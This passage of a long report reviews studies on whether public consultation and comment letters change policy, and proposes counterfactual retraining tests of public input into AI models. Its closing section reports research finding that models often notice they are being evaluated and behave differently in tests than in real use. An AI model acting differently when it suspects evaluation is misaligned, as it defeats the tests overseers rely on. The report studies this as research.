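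Authorities fully carried out 36% of the proposals, changed or partly carried out about 32%, and rejected or ignored the other 32%. Font and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a proposal or consultation affected the proposal's chances of being carried out, holding the other features constant.

| Comparison | Chance of being fully carried out |
|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully supportive / not both | 46% / 17% |
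| Low cost / high cost | 49% / 24% |
| Outside funding / none | 49% / 31% |
| Fits existing policy / challenges it | 42% / 26% |
| Participatory budget / other kind of consultation | 51% / 30% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information / none of these | 45% / 24% |

A proposal's success depended most on whether the people in charge liked it. The municipality's size, wealth and experience with consultation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any consultation. They also estimate a 17% chance of success for proposals that went against the authority's wishes, but this overstates how often authorities gave way because it covers every proposal that lacked full support from both politicians and civil servants, including some that one of the two strongly supported.

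Hindsight may explain part of the effect of support. The researchers relied largely on local informants, years after the events, and knowing whether a town carried out a proposal may have changed how much support they remembered. For example, an official may remember everyone having favored a cycle path because the town built it. Cost and outside funding are easier to check, and they had effects of about 25 and 18 points, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on memory alone.

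A consultation can affect policy even when the authority cherry-picks proposals. Suppose an authority has money for five of the 20 small projects it likes and lets residents choose. Every adopted proposal will suit the authority, but different residents would have chosen different projects, so the consultation has influence within the range the authority set. Participatory budgets work roughly this way. The authority commits the money in advance, and residents often monitor how it is spent. Font and colleagues suggest that these two features may explain the higher success rate.

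Researchers can tell whether an AI developer adopted the input faithfully or cherry-picked from it only if the input includes something the developer didn't want, such as the requests for erotica and tailored political content in OpenAI's survey.

### Comparing a draft rule with the final one

Researchers who study American regulation have better records. Since 1946, federal law has required agencies to publish most proposed rules, invite written comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing a final rule. Agencies must also respond to the substantive points. A researcher can therefore compare the draft, the comments and the final rule, and count only the changes made after the public commented, which avoids crediting commenters with ideas that were already in the draft.

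GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) compares two kinds of comments sent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): letters from mass comment campaigns, and comments that companies and organizations wrote themselves. In a mass comment campaign, an organization gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. The researchers collected about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. A typical campaign produced about 400 letters, though two produced more than 500,000 each, and the letters averaged 223 words. The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organizations, which were usually longer and more technical.

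The EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the other comments, but it referred to each campaign an average of three times and to each of the other comments an average of 14 times. To measure influence, the researchers checked whether the requested changes matched the actual ones on five points: who was regulated, which substances, the required results, the deadlines, and the monitoring. Campaigns' requests matched 26% of the time, and requests from the other comments matched 42% of the time.

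The researchers conclude that the EPA answered most letter campaigns but made no substantive changes because of them. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper from the same research, calls this procedural responsiveness without substantive responsiveness.

The figures are consistent with this conclusion but can't prove it. Campaigns run by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. A later deadline may be easier to grant, so the gap between 26% and 42% could partly reflect what people asked for rather than who asked. The method also can't detect when comments prevented a change. If 100,000 letters persuaded the EPA to keep a strict draft it had considered weakening, the draft and the final rule would be the same. Overall direction was also hard to judge because 18 of the 21 rules became stricter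 in some respects and more lenient in others.

Comment letters can also matter without changing a rule's text. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, the political scientist Steven Balla says mass comments can give political allies cover or put pressure on opponents, much as the Brussels panel did. He describes the evidence on whether comments change rules as mixed. Agencies have a legal reason to discount the number of comments, since the law requires them to consider relevant matter and doesn't make the comment period a vote. An AI developer that asks people to vote on principles doesn't have that reason to ignore the totals.

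Other studies find that comments have more influence. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites recent research showing that comments frequently change the content of regulations. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

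### Who gets cited and who gets their way

The most detailed comparisons of citation and influence concern the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC cites particular letters in the explanation it publishes when it adopts a rule. In May 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* presented a study by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker of more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC's proposals contain specific questions for the public, and the researchers used a language model to match the answers in each letter to those questions. This gave them about 395,000 positions, which they compared with the proposed rule and with what the SEC finally did.

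The SEC cited experts (academics, auditors and lawyers) far more often than their influence on the final rules would predict. Downing and colleagues infer that the SEC uses expert letters to explain its decisions even when it doesn't do what the experts ask. In *SEC Rulemaking*, Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues (2025) likewise found that academics' comments had no statistically significant effect at any stage of the process.

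Small investors showed the opposite pattern. The SEC cited them less often, and their views did not match adopted provisions any better than other people's. But when the SEC dropped a provision, their views were about 7 percentage points more likely than the average writer's to agree with that outcome. Downing and colleagues suggest that an agency under heavy criticism may find it easier and legally safer to abandon a provision than to rewrite it. A researcher who looked only at adopted text would have missed most of the influence that small investors seem to have had. The study measures agreement between letters and outcomes, and Downing and colleagues say it doesn't establish cause.

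Researchers have measured influence on agency rules by tracking citations and reused wording. Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, used citations in SEC rules to see which organizations the agency recognized. Those that had met with the SEC or hired its former staff were much more likely to be cited. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, looked for reused wording. They gathered all 264,709 comments on rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, and checked whose text reappeared in the explanations that agencies published with their final rules. Wealthier organizations did better on this measure, but those with more members did not. Reused wording shows that an agency paid attention to a comment, but the agency may have repeated an argument in order to reject it, and the explanation isn't the binding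 part of a rule.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, tried to fix this by recording the direction of each change. For 25 SEC rules on how companies are run, they listed every material change between the draft and the final version. They found the letters the SEC cited when explaining each change, and checked whether each letter's writer had asked for the change or for the opposite. Suppose the SEC drops a reporting requirement and cites two companies that opposed it and a pension fund that supported it. The change counts in favor of the companies and against the pension fund, although the SEC cited all three.

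By this measure, a letter from a publicly traded company averaged 0.354 more favorable changes, net of unfavorable ones, than a letter from an academic. The company letters also received 69.4% more citations. The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for the letters' length and sophistication.

This is one of the better text-based measures, but it still relies on the SEC's own account of its reasons. The agency could decide on a change first and then cite the letters that support it. Du and colleagues consider a similar objection, which they call "regulatory theater": the SEC might propose rules that are stricter than it wants, planning to relax them whatever people say. They respond that if investors had expected the SEC to relax a rule, the announcement should not have moved share prices much. Companies whose letters the SEC cited when it relaxed a rule in management's favor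 lost 0.7% of their value, relative to the market, over the three days around the final rule, while other companies that had asked for such changes gained 0.7%.

The price movements suggest that the final rules surprised investors, but they don't show that the letters changed the rules. The SEC could have planned a retreat that investors failed to foresee, or companies could have won it in private meetings. Du and colleagues treat the letters as the visible part of a wider lobbying effort.

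### Counting obligations instead of rules

All these studies depend on which unit the researcher counts. Nearly every long rule changes somewhere between draft and final version, so asking whether a rule changed is not very useful. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, counts individual obligations instead. An obligation here is a sentence saying what somebody must, must not or may do, such as a requirement that an operator inspect equipment. A program extracted these obligations from federal rules published between 2016 and 2026 and compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions.

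Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules added about 6,700 with no counterpart in the drafts. About 0.6% of surviving obligations changed in force, for example from "must" to "may". Leahey concludes that the process works more like a filter than line-by-line editing. This fits the finding that the SEC tends to drop provisions that small investors oppose, but Leahey did not look at what commenters had asked for, so he can't say why any obligation disappeared.

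The program compares wording, so when an agency thoroughly rewrites a sentence but keeps its meaning, the program counts one obligation as deleted and another as added. The true survival rate is therefore probably higher than 32%. The rate also varied by agency, from about 57% at the Treasury to 19% at the Interior Department.

These figures create a problem for any study that counts successful requests. If about two thirds of proposed obligations are dropped, someone who objected to obligations at random would seem to succeed about two thirds of the time. A commenter's success rate means little until researchers compare it with how often similar obligations were dropped when nobody mentioned them. The same comparison would help with AI rule documents. If participants criticize ten rules and the developer removes four of them in the next version, but also removes 40% of the rules nobody criticized,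 the criticism probably made no difference.

Counting by rule would work well for constitutions and the Model Spec, because both consist largely of separate instructions or examples. It would work less well for passages that explain values at length, where a change of emphasis may matter more than a deleted sentence.

### Influence before the draft appears

Public influence often begins before a draft appears, so comparing the draft with the final version can miss it. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposal, when they are also most open to alternatives. Some groups influence those decisions by meeting with officials. Others have anticipatory influence, which means that officials write the proposal with these groups' expected objections in mind, even if the groups do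 nothing. The better officials predict the objections, the fewer they receive and the less they need to change afterward.

A before-and-after comparison can go badly wrong, as an invented example shows. Two agencies each set a limit on a pollutant, and both end up at 18 units.

| | Limit the agency prefers | Proposed limit | Final limit | Apparent effect of outside pressure | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
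| Agency that expects a lawsuit | 10 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Agency that wants to look responsive | 18 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

The first agency wants a limit of 10 but proposes 18 because it expects companies to sue. The second wants 18 but proposes 10 so that it can make a concession later. Comparing the texts gives the wrong answer in both cases, and matching them more accurately would not help, because the texts don't show what each agency would have proposed without the pressure.

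Evidence of anticipatory influence is necessarily indirect. In the study by Downing and colleagues, companies' stated preferences agreed with the SEC's drafts 64% of the time, compared with 39% for small investors. Much of the companies' advantage therefore existed before anyone commented. The SEC may have anticipated their objections, and it had reason to. Du and colleagues list three SEC rules that courts struck down between 2011 and 2024, and suggest that the agency may pay more attention to those who can afford to sue. But the SEC may also have agreed with the companies or heard from them earlier. Companies that had met with SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft.

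Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, compared early and late influence on the rules that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act. He measured how companies' share prices moved in the minutes and hours after each announcement. Companies that had met with the Federal Reserve before a proposal gained more than expected when it came out, by tens of billions of dollars in total, and did better than their most similar competitors that had not had meetings. Companies that commented on a proposal did no better after the final rule than similar competitors that had not commented.

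Libgober's explanation is that officials have the most freedom before they publish a proposal and have lost much of it by the comment period. He is cautious about claiming causation, because the companies that sought meetings may have differed from their competitors in ways he could not measure. If a final rule benefits a whole industry equally, his comparison would also find no effect from a comment, even a decisive one, because the company that commented would gain no more than its silent competitors.

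Because of anticipatory influence, researchers need to distinguish the public's influence from the consultation's. An agency that correctly guesses public opinion and follows it is responsive to the public, even if the consultation it holds afterward changes nothing. Similarly, OpenAI's staff may have written cautious rules on political persuasion partly because they expected people to object to looser ones. The 80% agreement between its survey participants and the Model Spec could then partly reflect earlier public influence, although it could equally reflect values that the staff and the public already shared. The continuous ideas in Brussels may also reflect earlier public influence, since one of the documents that defined the earlier agenda was a party manifesto, which politicians write to win votes.

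Retraining a model on reversed survey answers would not detect this kind of influence if every arm started from rules that staff wrote with the same expectations about the public. A researcher would have to vary those expectations before anyone wrote a draft. For example, the researcher could randomly assign separate drafting teams different forecasts of what the public wants, then compare their drafts before any consultation took place. Political scientists have run roughly similar experiments on legislators, giving some information about public opinion and withholding it from others.

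## What happened when public opinion or procedure was varied at random?

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and, before the vote, gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts.

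The legislators who got the results were chosen at random, so the two halves should have been alike on average in party, experience and the views of their districts. Researchers who study consultations from documents can't rule out that officials already wanted what the public wanted. Some New Mexico legislators surely did too, but each half should have had about as many of them.

Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they normally do, and can if they have solid information about it.

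The direction of the effect depended on the survey results. Legislators who follow their districts move toward yes where residents like a proposal and toward no where they don't, so the two shifts can cancel out in the total. In New Mexico there was more room to move toward no. The bill, a tax rebate, passed the House 51 to 16, according to the vote-tracking organization Vote Smart (2008), so most legislators from supportive districts would probably have voted for it anyway. A later reanalysis fits this account, because its best estimate is that the survey results made legislators less likely to vote for the bill on average.

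The experiment varied whether legislators learned about public opinion, but it did not vary the opinion itself. Any letter might have made legislators warier of spending, or reminded them that somebody else knew what their voters wanted. Comparing supportive districts with unsupportive ones helps, but opinions were not assigned at random, so the two kinds of district may have differed in other ways. Sending some legislators reversed results would have shown whether they responded to the opinion itself, but it would have meant deceiving them before a real vote, a problem that doesn't arise when researchers train a test model on reversed input.

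*No Representation Without Information* describes an experiment in Pakistan that varied what local politicians were told about citizens' preferences without giving anyone false information. Of the 653 politicians who took part, all from one party, a random two-thirds received a report. Each report covered only one of six groups of citizens. The researcher formed the groups by gender and party affiliation, according to J-PAL's *Changing Politicians’ Responsiveness through the Provision of Voter Information in Pakistan*. A politician who read about women's preferences and one who read about men's both received a report from the same source, so receiving a report can't by itself explain a difference in what they did next. As with groups of people who rank a model's answers, the comparison is only useful on questions where the groups want different things.

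### When informed legislators talk to the others

Legislators in New Mexico work in the same building, so those who received survey results could have told colleagues about them. Such sharing would make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the results lower support for a bill by 20 percentage points among legislators who receive them, and by 8 points among colleagues who hear about them secondhand. Comparing the two halves would then show a difference of only 12 points.

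Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to measure how much legislators shared the results with each other, assuming that they pass information mainly to colleagues with similar politics. Coppock guessed the size of two effects, that of receiving the results directly and that of hearing about them, then subtracted both supposed effects from the recorded votes and tested whether the adjusted votes still varied with who was exposed to the information. If the guess was good, they would vary no more than expected by chance. Coppock repeated this for many pairs of guesses and took the pair that fitted best as the estimate. The total effect appeared to be nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported.

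That finding came from a coding error. Coppock's program treated all legislators as equally close to one another politically, so the model did not test the intended pattern of sharing. Three other researchers found the mistake when they tried to replicate the analysis, and Coppock (2017) published a correction.

| Change in the chance of voting for the bill | Original estimate (95% interval) | Corrected estimate (95% interval) |
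|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, in percentage points | −30 (−57.5 to 0) | −25 (−62.5 to +17.5) |
| Indirect effect, in percentage points | −22.5 (−32.5 to −2.5) | −15 (−32.5 to +20) |

The best estimates changed only a little, but both intervals now include zero by a wide margin. Coppock withdrew the claim that secondhand information had changed votes and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect, though one may still have occurred. The correction doesn't overturn Butler and Nickerson's result, since Coppock's model estimates two effects from the same votes, which makes each less certain. But the New Mexico experiment no longer supports the claim that the true effect was double the reported one.

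Separate training runs can't talk to each other, but contamination of the training data can shrink the difference between arms in the same way.

### Information that officials did not use

Butler and Nickerson's result suggests that officials will act on public opinion once they know it, but later experiments are less encouraging. In two field experiments reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite Kalla and Porter's extensive efforts to get legislators to look, only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second.

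Officials who opened the reports were no more accurate afterward about what their constituents thought. Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Low opening rates also make influence harder to detect. If 11% of officials open a report and it changes the votes of half of them, only 5.5% of all officials will vote differently, and a comparison between everyone invited and everyone not invited could easily miss that.

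The two sets of results are compatible. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators figures on proposals they were about to vote on, whereas Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look the figures up on a dashboard. The first experiment also measured votes, and the second measured knowledge of public opinion. Still, Kalla and Porter's results are a reason not to generalize from Butler and Nickerson's, which came from one special session in one state.

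Officials may also ask for the public's views and then not act on them. In the Pakistani experiment with 653 local politicians, 67% signed up for a report on citizens' preferences and chose what it should cover. *Political Responsiveness, Information Provision, and Capacity Gaps* (Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet, 2025) reports a separate trial there that gave senior politicians a telephone system for writing questions to citizens, who answered on their cell phones. The politicians were keen to use it and citizens responded at a fairly high rate, but the politicians did not use the answers to change how they dealt with voters or what services they delivered.

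The politicians' interest in what people think does not by itself show that public opinion influenced them. Likewise, a developer that pays for a survey and designs the questions carefully has shown that it wants to know what people think, but not that it uses the answers. *What Politicians Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, which describes an experiment on spending with 70% of Malawi's elected politicians, points out that research on what politicians know has rarely looked at real policy decisions.

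### The same opinions, a different procedure

Other researchers have varied the procedure for turning public opinion into a decision, rather than public opinion itself. The best-known example comes from an Indonesian program, financed by a World Bank loan, in which villages propose small building projects such as roads and wells. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 villages to choose their proposals either at a meeting of representatives, which was the usual procedure (32 villages), or by a direct vote open to all adults (17 villages).

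Each village chose two proposals, a general one and one that only women could decide on. Every village drew up its list of options the same way, with each hamlet nominating one project of each kind. The number of people who took part in the final choice differed. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200, while the direct votes drew an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

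With so many more people taking part, one might expect different projects to win. The table shows what the villages chose.

| Type of project | General, by vote (%) | General, by meeting (%) | Women's, by vote (%) | Women's, by meeting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59 | 61 | 47 | 32 |
| Water or sanitation | 12 | 13 | 35 | 26 |
| Irrigation | 24 | 19 | 12 | 29 |
| Other | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

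The general projects were almost the same. The women's projects differed more, but each village accounts for about 6 percentage points in the voting columns, and Olken found that chance could explain the differences.

But satisfaction rose sharply. In villages that voted, the share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher. The share who expected to benefit from the project was 18 points higher, and the share who expected to use it was 10 points higher. Overall satisfaction with the program was 13 points higher, and people were 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labor, money or something else to the construction. These differences appeared before anyone knew which proposals would be funded. The program later paid for only 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects.

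Olken's main explanation is that people were more satisfied because they had taken part. The strongest evidence is a comparison of men and women. Both could vote on the general project and were more satisfied with it, but only women could vote on the women's project, and only they were clearly more satisfied with it. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president didn't change, so voting had not simply made people happier with government in general.

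The projects themselves may account for some of the increase. When Olken controlled for the project's type, its location and how well it matched each person's preferences, the effect on whether people expected to benefit personally shrank by about a third, and the effect on whether they felt the project matched their wishes shrank by about a quarter. Local leaders may also have won support with promises. People in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them, and one village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for its neighbor's project by promising to press for a road there later. But only two of the people surveyed said that anyone had offered them something for their support.

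### What the Indonesian villages can and can't show

Olken varied the procedure for choosing projects, not what the villagers wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that their opinions had no influence on the projects. If the meetings already followed public opinion closely, a direct vote would produce similar projects because both procedures would reflect what the villagers wanted.

The meetings seem to have represented people reasonably well. Before the decisions, 64% of the men surveyed most wanted a road or bridge, and 64% of the general projects were roads or bridges. Among the women surveyed, 38% most wanted a road or bridge, and 37% of the women's projects were roads or bridges. This match is what one would expect from representative meetings, but it doesn't prove that the preferences caused the choices. A test of responsiveness would need villages where people wanted something else,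 such as wells, and would check whether the same procedure then produced wells.

The finding also depends on what counts as the outcome. Olken visited villages in all three provinces and found that people cared more about where a project would go than what it was. Almost everyone he interviewed preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet to their favorite one in another, which makes sense because hamlets can be one or two kilometers apart. Direct votes did change some locations. Women's projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets, while general projects tended to go to smaller hamlets closer to the village center. Someone who recorded only the type of project would have missed the change that villagers probably cared about most. A test on a model can go wrong in the same way if it measures only how often the model gives its views, when participants mainly cared about which subjects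 it gives them on.

At the same time, the women's projects moved slightly closer to the types that village leaders preferred, though this could easily be chance. Opening the final choice to everyone left the nomination step unchanged, and Olken suggests that leaders had more control over that step in poorer hamlets, so women there could vote for a nearby project but had little say in what it would be.

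People also adapted their nominations to the procedure in advance. In two provinces, hamlets learned how the village would decide only after they had drawn up their lists of ideas, but in the third, North Sumatra, they knew beforehand. Villages there that expected a vote nominated more roads, the most popular kind of project, and fewer water and sanitation projects than villages that expected a meeting. Researchers struggle to find this kind of anticipatory influence in government documents, but random assignment made it possible to detect here.

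Olken notes that with 49 villages he could have missed small effects on the projects. He also notes that he surveyed people only once after the decision, and that their satisfaction might fade if they noticed over the years that voting produced the same roads as before.

### A larger experiment in Afghanistan

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov repeated the comparison in 250 Afghan villages. Half of the villages chose projects by secret ballot, and in the other half, an elected village council chose them after a public meeting. An average of 251 people voted in the ballots, about 60% of adults, compared with 143 villagers at the meetings. Among those at the meetings, about half of the council members gave an opinion, but only one in eight male villagers and one in twenty women did.

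The researchers could measure influence better than Olken could. Before the villages learned which procedure they would use, surveyors had asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women which project they wanted, so the researchers could check whose preferences the results matched. Their working paper, *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013), found that the procedure had no significant effect on the types of project that villages selected. But villages usually selected about three projects, and the leaders' favorite was less likely to come first after a ballot than after a meeting.

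Ordinary men's favorites did not become significantly more likely to come first. Weakening one group's influence evidently doesn't transfer it to another group, at least not detectably in a sample of 250 villages. Some of the influence may have gone to ordinary women, but the researchers had no survey of their preferences.

The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), reports that ballots reduced leaders' influence over the type and location of projects. It also reports that people in villages with ballots had a better opinion of the local economy and government, but finds no systematic evidence that the projects did more good on average.

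In the working paper, the researchers attribute the improved opinions to the outcomes, since most projects were under way by the time of the survey and people could see what they were getting. They take the result as a sign that leaders had been diverting resources for their own benefit. But Olken's villagers were more satisfied before anything was built, even though the general projects were of the same types. Taking part may therefore explain some of the Afghan result too. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the procedure changed both who took part and which projects came first.

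### What carries over to models

The clearest lesson for AI developers is to measure participants' satisfaction separately from changes in the model. In Indonesia, the share of people who felt that a project matched their wishes rose by 21 points, with almost no change in the types of general projects. A developer could get similarly favorable answers from the people it consults and still train the same model as before. Satisfaction may still be valuable, for instance because people accept a rule more readily after voting on it, but it isn't evidence that the opposite vote would have produced a different rule. Asking people who did not take part is a useful check, because if only participants prefer the new model, their preference may come more from taking part than from the model itself.

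In an experiment on officials, only 2.3% of legislators opened a dashboard they were invited to view, so the invitation had almost no chance of changing anything. A tester should therefore record whether the staff who wrote the rules read the public's input. If they ignored it, checking this record would be a cheaper way to find out than retraining the model.

Tests of AI systems should also use random assignment, though they have less to balance. Butler and Nickerson needed it because no two legislators are alike. A tester can give every arm an identical starting model, but some parts of the process still differ by accident. The tester should randomly assign drafting teams to the real or the reversed comments, and should split any group of participants in two at random. The tester should also keep every run in its assigned arm. Three of Olken's villages ended up with a different procedure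 from the one they were randomly assigned, and he analyzed them under the assigned one because villages that switch may be unusual. Similarly, if a tester drops training runs that crash or turn out badly, the remaining runs may be unusual.

Tests on a trained AI system can avoid the main handicap of all these studies, which is that a government can't go back to the same starting point and decide again. Each New Mexico legislator voted on the bill once, either with the survey results or without them, and nobody can know how a particular legislator would have voted in the other case. Butler and Nickerson could estimate only an average effect across many people, and Coppock found that the New Mexico legislature was too small to support much more than that. A developer can train copies of the same saved model on different inputs, and can repeat the runs to measure how much the copies differ by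 chance, which is impossible with a legislature.

That advantage applies only to the part of the process that runs on a computer. The people who summarize comments, draft rules and approve changes are more like the legislators. A developer has few such teams, and perhaps only one group of executives who can approve a new rule. Even if the developer repeats the training as often as it can afford, it can ask those executives to make the real decision only once.

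## How should a result be read, and can the test be gamed?

The result of a counterfactual test needs interpreting, because a developer can consider the public's input and still end up with an unchanged model, or change the model without giving people a say in anything that matters to them. A developer that knows how the test works can also design a consultation that is almost certain to pass.

### When behavior stays the same

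Suppose participants ask a developer to stop its chatbot from sharing its own views on contested questions, and the test finds that their input made no difference. This result has four likely explanations, and each needs a different check.

A test may show almost no effect because the model already behaved as participants wanted before training. Training on their answers would then make little difference compared with training without them. This can't explain a null result in a test that included an arm with reversed answers, because a responsive process would have changed the model in that arm. The tester should therefore score the starting model and add a reversed arm if the test didn't have one.

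The developer may instead have considered the request and refused it for reasons it published, as OpenAI did with tailored political content. The models in every arm were then trained on the same rule, even though the developer had considered the input. The tester can check whether the developer applies its reason consistently. If the developer cites the risk of mass persuasion but sells tailored political advertising, that reason can't be the whole explanation. The tester can also give the reviewers a similar request that avoids the stated risk. If they refuse that too, they probably had some other reason.

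A third possibility is that the input disappeared before or during training. To find where, the tester compares the arms' summaries, then their rules, then their training examples, and looks for the first stage where the arms match. The tester can also write the reversed rule directly into one arm's constitution and train again. If behavior now changes, the training works and the input disappeared earlier. If it doesn't, the training itself may be the problem, as when Bhatia and colleagues reversed every preference and PPO still produced nearly the same model.

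Finally, the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. For example, a test with five models per arm might find a difference of 1 percentage point. If the standard deviation between runs on the same input is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4, which rules out a large effect. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the interval runs from about −11 to 13 and rules out very little. To check whether the test can detect an effect, the tester can also add examples of an unusual habit, such as bringing up the hoopoe, directly to one arm's training data. If the test misses this habit, it could easily have missed the public's influence too.

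### When behavior changes

A clear difference between arms shows that the input had an effect, but participants may be worse off for having given it. They might ask for fewer refusals and get a chatbot that refuses more. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox: people get a worse outcome by taking part than by staying away. Bachmann and colleagues propose testing for it by running an AI system with and without each group's preferences and counting how often the group would prefer the outcome that left its preferences out. They also suggest comparing the system's output with what it would produce if it ignored everybody. In a retraining test, participants could choose between answers from a model trained on their input and answers from one trained without it, without being told which is which.

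The change may also be limited to the prompts in the test. Suppose the organizers used the voting age and inheritance tax as examples during the consultation. If the retrained chatbot stops giving opinions on those two subjects but still gives them on school uniforms and rent control, it has learned how to answer a few questions rather than a general policy. Reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects would reveal this difference, which a single average could hide.

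Averages can also hide a developer's refusal to change anything important. In a hypothetical example, participants make ten requests. Eight concern details such as emoji and greetings, and the slope for each is 0.9. The other two concern privacy and political neutrality, and the slope for both is zero. The plain average is 0.72, but if participants consider each serious request ten times as important as each small one, the weighted average is only 0.26. The tester needs to collect these importance ratings before anyone knows which requests succeeded.

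### How to pass without giving up anything

The easiest way for a company to pass the test is to ask only questions where it would accept any answer. At the lowest level of public involvement that Ovadya and colleagues describe, the company decides when to consult people and what to ask them. A company that earns money when its chatbot recommends certain products could ask the public only about tone, emoji and the length of answers, then follow the results faithfully. A properly run test would show a steep slope on every question, even though the public had no chance to object to the recommendations.

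Starter statements can have a similar effect even when participants can add their own. In Collective Constitutional AI, several of the organizers' examples ended up among the public's principles, apparently without any intent to steer the result. A developer that wanted to keep out awkward principles could supply a hundred pleasant statements, which would take up most of the votes and leave the awkward ones with too few to be considered.

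Even a formal right of veto depends on which drafts are available. Suppose 30% of the participants dislike a draft that lets the company use conversations for advertising, and they all prefer the same 80 of the 100 available drafts to it. Under the rule that Chooi and colleagues propose, they can block it because a group of that size needs to prefer more than 70% of the drafts. If the company adds 40 drafts that they like even less, the 80 they prefer make up only 57% of the total, and they lose the veto even though the rule and their preferences haven't changed.

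A company that recruits participants only from its paying subscribers will seldom hear from people who left because of something it did. The test won't reveal their absence, because it checks only whether input from the people who took part changes the model's behavior.

A developer could also run a responsive process on a research model and release a different model. A partial safeguard is to score the released model on the same prompts and check that its scores fall within the range of the models trained on the real input.

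The counterfactual test exposes the trick of proposing a stricter rule than one wants and then appearing to give way. If the comments were reversed, the concession would be the same, because it never depended on what people said.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Letting outsiders choose the subjects and the input variants makes it harder for the developer to avoid awkward questions. The outsiders should include some requests that go against the developer's interests. But critics might pick requests that no sensible company would grant, so it is better to let a panel with mixed views choose, or the participants in an open first round.

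Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on the company's internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. They also expected different terms for later reviews. But if someone testing the effect of public input worked under the same terms, the developer could veto a report that it had failed the test, and readers might never learn about it.

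Keeping the test prompts secret stops a developer from training on them. But they may not stay secret after the first use, because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the prompts are fair. Testers can address both problems by publishing each set of prompts after use and writing a new set for the next test.

Registering a plan in advance stops the developer from searching through the results for something that changed. OpenAI did this for a related purpose in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior, then checked them against real use after release. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, a figure that includes predictions made in retrospect for earlier models. But a developer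 can register a plan full of safe questions, or try several tests privately and register only one it expects to pass. Registering the plan before the consultation opens and reporting every registered test would leave less room for this.

Publishing reasons for refusals lets people compare one decision with another, but a company can always write a good reason after making up its mind. At the second level in the framework by Ovadya and colleagues, the company has to implement the public's decision unless it amends or vetoes that decision through a process or criteria fixed in advance. This is harder to abuse, though it still depends on how broadly the company words the criteria, since a phrase like "unacceptable risk" could cover almost anything.

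### When a model recognizes the test

Keeping prompts secret helps little if the model can tell that they belong to a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This matters for tests of public input because a model that suspects it is being evaluated may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

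A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and when it does, it may behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

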